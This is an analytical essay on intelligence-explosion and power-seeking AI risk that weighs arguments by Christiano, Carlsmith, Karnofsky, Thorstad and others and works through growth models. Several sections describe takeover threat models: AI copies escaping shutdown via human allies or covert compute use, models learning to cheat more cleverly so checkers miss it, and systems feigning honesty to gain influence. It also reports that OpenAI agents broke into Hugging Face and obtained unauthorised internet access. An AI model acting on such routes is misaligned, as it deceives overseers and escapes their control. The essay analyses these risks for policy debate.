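One reply is that AI would also do safety research, like the ten thousand AI researchers in the essay discussed earlier. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could accelerate safety research, and Christiano to some extent relies on it. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution during the explosion.

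There is some evidence that AI can do work of this kind. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems, working by themselves, have produced better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. They cite *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026). The weak-to-strong problem is a proxy for the future problem of supervising systems smarter than people. Usually, a weak model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers already have the correct labels, so they can measure how much the stronger model outperforms the weak one and how close it comes to the performance it would have reached with correct labels.

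An automated researcher is well suited to a problem where each attempt can be scored, because it can try an idea, check the score and try another as often as its computing power allows. Success on such a problem shows that AI can search for better training methods without much human help, and these methods could be very useful if they carry over to stronger models. But nobody has the right answers for a superhuman system that may be hiding its goals, so nobody can score the search in the same way.

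Christiano's lectures describe a related problem: when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of its tasks and the checkers catch three-quarters of the cases, so they observe a rate of 15%. An automated researcher then changes the training, and the observed rate falls to 1%. The model may now cheat on a little over 1% of tasks, with the checkers still catching three-quarters of the cases. Or it may still cheat on 20%, with the checkers catching only one case in twenty. Both possibilities produce the same observed rate, so a researcher that aims only to lower that rate has no reason to prefer the first. The second is much more dangerous because the developers think they have solved the problem.

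Capability research has less of this problem. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test whether a change accelerates their own progress. If AI speeds up whatever people can measure easily, it may speed up capability research more than the parts of safety research that matter most. That is plausible, though success on one measurable problem is little evidence for or against it. Some measurable safety work is still useful. Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) will help for the next few generations of models. Theoretical work might also go well, since a proof is usually easier to check than to find, but researchers would first have to state the alignment problem precisely enough to prove something about it.

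A company could also put most of its AI researchers on safety. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage this through tax incentives, prizes and allocations of computing power. But those AI researchers wouldn't be improving capability, so the company would also be limiting its pace.

### Limiting the pace

Leading figures in the industry say they want to be able to do this. In a statement reproduced by Jack Clark of Anthropic, signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Chan's co-authors, wrote in September 2026 that the moment called for "extreme caution". According to Insurance Journal's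 *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), he expects companies to slow down voluntarily.

Ord lists several possible restrictions, which could come from legislation, industry practice or a company's own policy. They include a limit on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some approaches to recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting capability growth over a given period. They propose that governments consider allowing further development only with adequate safety measures, such as robust monitoring of automated research, and that governments prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

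A monthly limit requires an agreed measure of capability, and if the measure were poor, a company could stay within the limit while improving in ways the measure missed. Outsiders would also need to know what was happening inside companies, which use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider mandatory reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is improving, and perhaps independent auditors stationed inside the companies, like the nuclear regulator's resident inspectors. Some outside measurement has begun. On 5 November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The assessment is listed in the references to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

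People could also try to speed up the slow steps. In the earlier example, cutting the year of testing and public decisions to a month would let them finish just in time without slowing AI. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans, the safe use of AI within government, and early preparation of legal and physical safeguards, which take years to establish. Speeding up every decision would be hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent advisers could remove the limits that human brains and institutional schedules impose.

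The power to slow AI down could be abused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favoured, and so help create the concentration of power they fear. Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI, including medical cures that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is an extreme assumption, a six-month delay would lead to roughly 30 million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone now alive by about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.04 points would be enough. On these figures, someone who accepts anything like Christiano's estimates could easily think a delay worthwhile if people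 used the time well, but someone who thinks the whole risk is one in ten thousand could not.

Those who want a pause must also decide when it should happen. Christiano told Patel that AI developers should stop improving their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, if they discovered a serious problem during an intelligence explosion and slowed down, someone could steal the system and carry on without them. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, and his estimate that better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano admitted that few people share his view.

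*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil on 27 November 2026. One objection raised in the debate was: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." An early pause might end before the danger became obvious, and it might be difficult to agree on another. During an early pause, developers would also be studying weaker systems, with less help from AI. This is a serious objection to a general pause intended to give people time to think, but it is a weaker objection to Christiano's proposal, because better security would make a later pause more useful even if the first one persuaded nobody.

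## The view that power-seeking is dangerous without an explosion

Christiano tied the danger less closely to an explosion in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he wrote that fast progress would make things worse but that he was "scared even if we have several years". Others think that AI systems no smarter than people could disempower humanity. If they are right, much of the danger exists without an explosion, so an explosion adds less to it than many people suppose.

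On this view, human-level systems might be able to take power, and superhuman systems might take it even if they arrived slowly. Either claim could be true without the other. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the usual case for AI risk before criticising it. The outline includes a slow version, which requires AI to become superhuman but not to do so quickly. In that version, superhuman AI gradually comes to control the future because its intelligence helps it gain more power and resources than people do.

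### Three routes to power

Bales and colleagues distinguish three routes to power: superior ability, sheer numbers, and authority that people hand over. Only the first, which might let a system design new weapons or profit from the stock market, requires superhuman systems.

The routes can also be combined. An army colonel doesn't need extraordinary intelligence to attempt a coup, because the state has already given him soldiers. If a military let AI operate its drones, a system with a colonel's abilities might be in a similar position. If every drone ran a copy of that system, the system might not have to persuade anyone to join the coup. A system with neither drones nor copies would need more skill to compensate.

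### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky sets out the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that AI systems with roughly human abilities are working together to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they could succeed.

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, and his calculation relies on this difference. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy of the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for one year each. That many copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces with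 their reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends on the ratio of the training cost to the running cost. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If he had used hers with the same training cost, he would have got 30 million copies, though he notes that her central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his. Chan and colleagues estimate more recently that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. This is a lower bound, but it is a reason for some caution. A few million copies would be about as many as the members of the US armed forces, a formidable organisation but not a rival to humanity.

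Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and they could research how to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks their numbers could then grow explosively, perhaps to billions. This comes close to an intelligence explosion, since AI would be doing the research that makes AI more powerful. The argument doesn't require any individual AI to be superhuman, but its most alarming version still includes a fast feedback loop.

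Karnofsky thinks switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they could recruit human allies to rent other servers for them, or appear to work for their company while using its computers for their own purposes. He also doubts that running only a few copies would be safe. In a world full of computers that could run human-level AI, a single system that got loose could multiply, and from outside this might look like people renting servers to trade shares.

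The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the systems would work together. It isn't fanciful, since OpenAI's agents did coordinate when they broke into Hugging Face. But Grace describes a world in which AI systems multiply and have all sorts of aims, such as directing traffic or making Walmart profitable. The system working for Walmart plans and forecasts as a good executive would, but it doesn't try to control the world for Walmart's sake, because nothing in its design makes it pursue profit by every possible means. Three hundred million such systems might be no more dangerous than the same number of employees. Karnofsky responds to talk of a balance of power by arguing that the total strength of AI compared with that of humans is what matters, but that is true only if the AI systems are mostly on the same side.

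### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asks a more basic question, which is how likely people are to build and use power-seeking systems at all. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. In 2021 he gave each a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
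| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's future prospects | 95% |

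Multiplying these gives the 5% estimate that he later raised to more than 10%.

None of the premises is about speed. The systems in the first premise need to beat people at only some of the important tasks, so they don't have to be superhuman in general. No single system has to rule the world, either. He points out that no single human rules the chimpanzees, but chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them.

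Rapid gains in capability could still add substantially to the danger. Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40% partly because he thinks people might well contain the damage, especially if take-off is slow. If an explosion made the fourth and fifth premises certain and changed nothing else, the total would rise from about 5% to nearly 20%. The difference between a fast and a slow take-off could be even larger, because his 5% already covers both. Someone could accept every number in the table and still think that preventing an explosion was the best way to reduce the risk.

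### How influence could pass to AI without a sudden seizure

In Carlsmith's argument, some AI systems seek power and people fail to stop them. *What failure looks like* begins with a less conspicuous process. Christiano observes that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, and that machine learning will make it work much better, but that it helps less with goals that are hard to measure. For example, a police force can learn by experiment how to reduce the number of reported crimes, but it could do this by discouraging people from reporting crimes instead of preventing them.

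At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the economy and government become more complicated, people need AI to do this too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Investors own more and more on paper while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

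The second half of Christiano's essay is about systems that do seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. If people favour systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems could behave well for years. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might leave people unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems would then have less reason to cooperate, and each failure could set off others. Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

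It is unclear how likely such a general failure would be. AI systems that already had a lot of influence might lose it in the disorder, so they would have a reason to prevent a breakdown and to restrain one another. That reason would be weaker if they expected people to take their influence back later.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI system ever sought power. They think economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without them. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive, and one that wants to crush a protest needs soldiers willing to do it. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend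 to be less answerable to them. AI that did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the security forces could put every government in that position.

Competition would push people towards this outcome. Companies that required human approval for each decision would lose business to those that didn't, and armies that required it would be at a similar disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people remain well off but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, where they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Taxing AI and sharing out the money would protect people only as long as the state remained willing to support them, since they would rely on it for income and it would no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, including human oversight of critical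 decisions and limits on what AI may own, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

If a company hands its purchasing to AI because AI is cheaper, the company intends the transfer, so the system has not sought power. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe could consist entirely of such decisions, with every system doing what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. Carlsmith excludes such outcomes from his estimate. But the influence-seeking systems in the second half of Christiano's essay are clearly power-seeking.

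Gradual disempowerment is therefore mostly a separate danger, and it is weak evidence that power-seeking would be dangerous without an explosion. It does make power-seeking easier, because a system that already manages a country's payments and weapons needs much less ability to take control than one that starts with a rented server. Its chance of success can therefore rise without the system becoming more capable. An explosion might even reduce this part of the danger. Christiano notes that faster progress makes AI less likely to be in wide use before the crisis comes. The same basic problems would then arise inside one company instead of across the world.

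### Whether slow progress would be safer

Slow progress gives people time to become dependent on AI. Christiano said in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, that once people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, they would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI workers could stop them from trying. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. A country might therefore lose the engineers it needs to run its power grid well before AI can run the grid reliably.

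Over time, more organisations can also acquire dangerous systems. Carlsmith compares these systems to a new breed of chimpanzee, cleverer than people, that works for food and entertainment but would seize power if doing so got it more of either. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or win a senate race, somebody would use them, and people who refused to would lose to those who did. The more organisations that have this choice, the more likely it is that one will choose badly.

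People may also get used to small failures. Christiano worries that if people are good at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to alarm them before a very large one. Even clear warnings don't always prompt enough action. Carlsmith mentions that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus on climate change by the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

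Slow progress, however, gives people many chances to learn, and they sometimes do. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people might contain each incident and respond with recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build far fewer reactors, and people have so far chosen not to clone human beings. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's argument might therefore still agree with Ord about speed.

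Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar point about gradual disempowerment. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms from AI gradually building up until society collapses. According to Jedlička, both accounts include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in government may organise long before they do, just as customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money early. He doesn't think this makes the future safe, because he expects the conflict itself to be very disruptive.

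The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss whether people would notice and resist. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, and that automated security forces could eventually put down protests before they had much effect. But this argument is strongest for the later stages. Early on, governments still need taxpayers and soldiers, so opposition would have a good chance of succeeding if people saw the need for it. Jedlička is right that a gradual account has to explain why people would fail to stop the process during those years.

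The answer depends partly on how quickly a country that limits AI's power would fall behind economically. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 3% a year, while the other hands decisions to AI and grows by 6%. The second economy will be twice the size of the first after about 24 years, which leaves time to negotiate limits that apply to both. If handing decisions to AI allowed growth of 30% a year, the second economy would be twice the size of the first after about three years.

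## The view that the combined danger is small or wrongly described

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Carlsmith disagree about what makes power-seeking AI dangerous, but all think the danger is serious. Sceptics doubt that it is, for several largely independent reasons. Some think AI capability won't grow explosively, and others think society will adopt AI too slowly for any sudden change. Still others think very capable AI needn't have goals of its own, or that an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would abandon a bad goal on reflection.

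### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He argues against the expectation, held by many people, that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a long period until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is a very strong claim. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so most advocates assume faster growth. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad describes it, the first doubling takes seven and a half months, but a thousandfold increase comes just before the end of month 18, as the curve rises towards infinity. But rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 implied that it would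 be infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected world population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad therefore puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. He says they need strong evidence that such growth will happen and last, and that showing it is physically possible isn't enough. He also gives four reasons to doubt such growth.

Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Drug companies got over forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because research effort rose about eighteenfold, an increase of only 14% for each doubling. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.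 Physical limits matter too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Exponential increases in computing power have also brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other measures.

Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for an explosion are too weak to overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports his claim about proportionate gains by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. This is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and Turing may have been much better than other people at designing machines without being much more intelligent. Bostrom assumes that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supports this by supposing that computer capacity doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort,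 but the effort wasn't constant.

Bales and colleagues think Chalmers's claim that gains in intelligence produce matching gains in design ability is less outlandish than it seems. The matching gain could take years of trial and error, and the pattern need only last until AI is far beyond the human level. This makes superhuman AI more plausible, but it doesn't support expecting it within months.

The evidence of 2025 and 2026 weakens some of Thorstad's case. By Anthropic's own measurements, AI already does a fast-growing share of the company's research with little supervision. AI is therefore already helping to build better AI, which makes a sharp acceleration a less extraordinary prediction than it was when he wrote. A rapidly growing supply of AI researchers could also make up for ideas becoming harder to find, at least for a while. Thorstad can fairly reply that AI researchers will run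 out of easy discoveries too, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Anthropic's figures don't show that bottlenecks will disappear, and they don't affect the physical limits set by the size of atoms. His point about chess ratings was weak from the start. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

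A more serious limitation is that Thorstad argues against a much larger explosion than the one Chan and colleagues describe. He concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His own example of a bottleneck allows a tenfold acceleration, which would fit five years of progress into six months. His argument is strong against machines thousands of times more intelligent than people, but not against a short burst of progress that ends somewhat above the human level.

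Thorstad also explains how arguments for catastrophe weaken without an intelligence explosion. If AI improves slowly, it is harder to see how one system could dominate the rest. If its abilities are less extreme, proponents have to explain how it could destroy humanity, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. And if the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that matter. Carlsmith can answer the first point, since he thinks many systems could disempower people without any one of them ruling the world. The second point still needs an answer. The third is less persuasive now that AI agents have broken out of their tests and into another company.

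El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, relies more on the historical record. He claims that by November 2025 nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or intractable lethal misalignment in AI, and that human researchers had originated every major advance in AI design since 2023. He also argues that research was producing less for the money. Annual spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

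Events in 2026 have made part of this record out of date. AI systems working on their own found better solutions than human experts did to one problem in safety research, and OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, which is hard to explain unless the agents had some awareness of their situation. El Louadi is still right that nobody has seen AI improve itself through many generations without human involvement. But this is weak evidence about the future, because that kind of self-improvement requires AI to do most of the research, so it couldn't have started while people were doing that work.

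El Louadi also thinks that talk of extinction distracts the public from unemployment, surveillance and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. That may be a good reason to change our priorities, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Chan and colleagues worry about the concentration of power too, and think an intelligence explosion would make it worse.

### AI as normal technology

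In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have large effects. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

In their argument about speed, they separate the invention of a method from the products made with it, and both from the spread of those products through society. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates this with language models. Companies turned the models into code editors, and individuals then began using the editors to make simple apps. He stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. For example, a model might pass a law exam but be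 no use to a law firm because it occasionally invents a case.

Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind technical ability, because institutions and regulators can only move so fast. A hospital with an AI that diagnoses better than its doctors would still need trials, insurance and new procedures. They have since argued in their newsletter that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts, not even artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). They have also asked whether AI could slow science down, since scientists can produce more papers without making more progress.

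People who hold this view also look for safety outside the model, because they think harm depends on who uses a system, what for, and what it has permission to do. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will go to customers or to victims of fraud, so giving the model better goals wouldn't prevent the fraud, but a good spam filter might. Similarly, a system with a bad goal can do little without access to money or machinery, and organisations have reason to withhold that access until the system has proved reliable in smaller tasks. Banks, hospitals and power companies would then do much of the work of keeping AI safe.

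The LessWrong reply *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. It suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for nearly the opposite reason, that AI is so unusual that the West cannot safely slow down its defences.

Slow adoption offers protection where people decide whether to adopt AI. But an intelligence explosion would happen largely inside an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready. The explosion could be over before most hospitals had bought an earlier version. A power-seeking system could also act without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they obtained unauthorised internet access. Slow adoption would still help after the explosion, because fewer banks and weapons would already be under AI control if a system escaped. The agents' unauthorised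 access also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since better isolation might have prevented it regardless of their goals.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, proposes the speed of experiments as a limit that doesn't depend on institutions. Greater intelligence helps a scientist choose which hypothesis to test but doesn't make the test faster. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012.

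In Luuk's model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the agent picks a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. When r is 0.1, an ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 picks a useful hypothesis 19% of the time and a superhuman agent with a β of 0.9 does so 91% of the time, so the superhuman agent progresses nearly five times as fast. Even if useful hypotheses were extremely rare, the superhuman agent could never be more than nine times as fast, because its β is nine times as high. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow and 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster.

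The ceiling is low only because of the numbers Luuk chose. It would be 900 if the ordinary agent's β were 0.001, and nobody has measured where people belong on this scale. A real system might also devise quicker tests or run many at once. Luuk admits that purely digital work can avoid the bottleneck, and much AI research is digital, so his argument is weak against a software-driven explosion. It applies better to what a superhuman system could do afterwards in a laboratory or factory. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he recommends limiting what AI systems are permitted to do. In his digital simulation, adding steps that required authorisation reduced the superhuman agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8.

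### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that superhuman ability could come from many services with bounded tasks instead of a single agent. One service might design a drug, another might predict its side effects, and a third might plan how to manufacture it, while people decided whether to go ahead. Together the services could be far more capable than any human team, but none of them would have a reason to acquire money or avoid being switched off. AI research could also be divided among such services, so an intelligence explosion could happen without any power-seeking.

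Grace gives a reason to think that people might prefer less goal-directed systems. Systems can pursue a goal to different degrees. A thermostat pursues a temperature of 68 degrees in a very limited way, while a system that pursued it with great ingenuity might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire. Most buyers would want something much closer to the thermostat, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If highly goal-directed systems tend to cause trouble, customers have a reason to avoid them before they become a danger to everyone.

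The obvious reply is that developers are now building agents. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, an early attempt to turn a language model into an assistant that pursues goals on the internet, and suggest that such systems might become the norm. A service that waits for a person to choose each step is slower and more expensive than an agent that chooses for itself. By 2026, OpenAI was testing more than a thousand agents at once. A company can also connect several bounded services to a planning program, and the combination may behave like an agent even if no part of it does.

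Drexler's proposal therefore looks better as advice than as a forecast. Grace's point still holds after the change, because an agent can work on a long task without pursuing it at any cost. Christiano noticed that the agents at Hugging Face had no ambition to take over completely, though they were willing to break into another company.

### Whether an intelligent system would keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, the kind people have. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. Programs that play Go have superhuman instrumental intelligence, but they are harmless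 because their calculations cover only the game.

To become dangerous, a Go-playing program would have to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare it to a soldier who learns to think like a general. A soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a system that can take this wider view wouldn't also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

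Intelligent people have often done enormous harm without questioning their aims, which suggests that a superhuman AI might well not question its own. But none of those people were superhuman, and much greater intelligence might make such questioning more common.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why a system might reflect on its goal and keep it. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is its present one, so it judges them by how many paperclips would result. Keeping its goal will usually lead to more. There are exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the system changes its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of them if it does. Häggström leaves open some questions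 about what would follow if there were objective moral truths.

In his reply, he assumes that the system has one clear goal. Training might instead produce a mixture of habits and preferences, more like a person's, and such a system might change a great deal when it reflected, for better or worse.

Grace suggests that the starting point might be fairly good. People's values differ, so an AI doesn't need exactly the right values to be acceptable. She notes that image generators trained on photographs hardly ever produce a face without a nose, and thinks systems that learn values from human examples might get similarly close to human values. But she accepts that a system that only pretended to share our values could have almost any goals.

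If Müller and Cannon are right, greater capability would make a system less likely to seek power. In the invented figures given earlier, a superhuman system reached slowly would be no more dangerous than a human-level one only if its chance of seeking power fell from 10% to about 0.5%. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable AI without general intelligence could still do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

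## How fast and how far an explosion could raise capability

Thorstad doubts that AI progress could run away, because good ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues agree that ideas get harder to find, but think a fast-growing workforce of AI researchers might still find them at an increasing rate. Most of the recent estimates of how fast an explosion could be use economists' equations for comparing these two effects.

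### The feedback loop

In a software-driven explosion, AI systems join the research workforce and help build better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce further. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that the systems match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

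Such a workforce would face four main frictions. It would use up the easy discoveries, and many of its members might duplicate one another's work. It would need computing power for experiments and data for training. People might still have to do some tasks. Some processes, such as training a large model, take a long time no matter how many researchers there are.

The standard model covers only the first friction. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how little computation a company needs to train a model of a given ability. Let E be the amount of research labour. The rate at which software improves is then

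dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. When AI does all the research, research labour (E) grows in proportion to the level of software (A). Substituting A for E gives a rate of improvement proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so the percentage growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β.

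Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, r, as λ/β. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and fades if r is below 1. Ord also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, called p here to avoid confusion. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, then r is 2 but p is 1.3. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either shows whether progress accelerates, but their values are not interchangeable.

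### A tenfold acceleration in a year and a half

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three fields of AI by comparing growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

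The data are poor. Counting papers on language models leaves out relevant work from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not yearly figures. And computing power grew enormously in those years, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from having more chips.

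Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how fast progress could become. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the present pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. These figures assume that AI research is fully automated, that r stays constant, and that no other bottleneck appears.

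During those 17 months, software would improve about as much as it would in 40 months at today's pace. If the equation still held after that, software quality would become infinite in less than two more months. Nobody expects this to happen, so the equation must fail at some point, but it can't be used to predict when.

The 17-month figure is also less reliable than the estimates of r suggest. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Ho and Whitfill admit that a λ above 1 is unrealistic, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and they hope only that the ratio is about right. If both exponents were half as large, r would be unchanged, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. Software would also have to improve more than 100,000-fold to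 get there, rather than about 370-fold, so it would be much more likely to reach some limit first.

The calculation may also be too cautious because it starts from today's pace of progress. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of equally good AI systems would presumably increase that pace immediately.

### Computing power and other bottlenecks

If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold in a year, it would still have roughly the same chips to test ideas on. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending and people for one-third. Under a common assumption about how the two combine, doubling labour alone would increase effective research by only 26%. The estimate of r would then fall by two-thirds, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to one of 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

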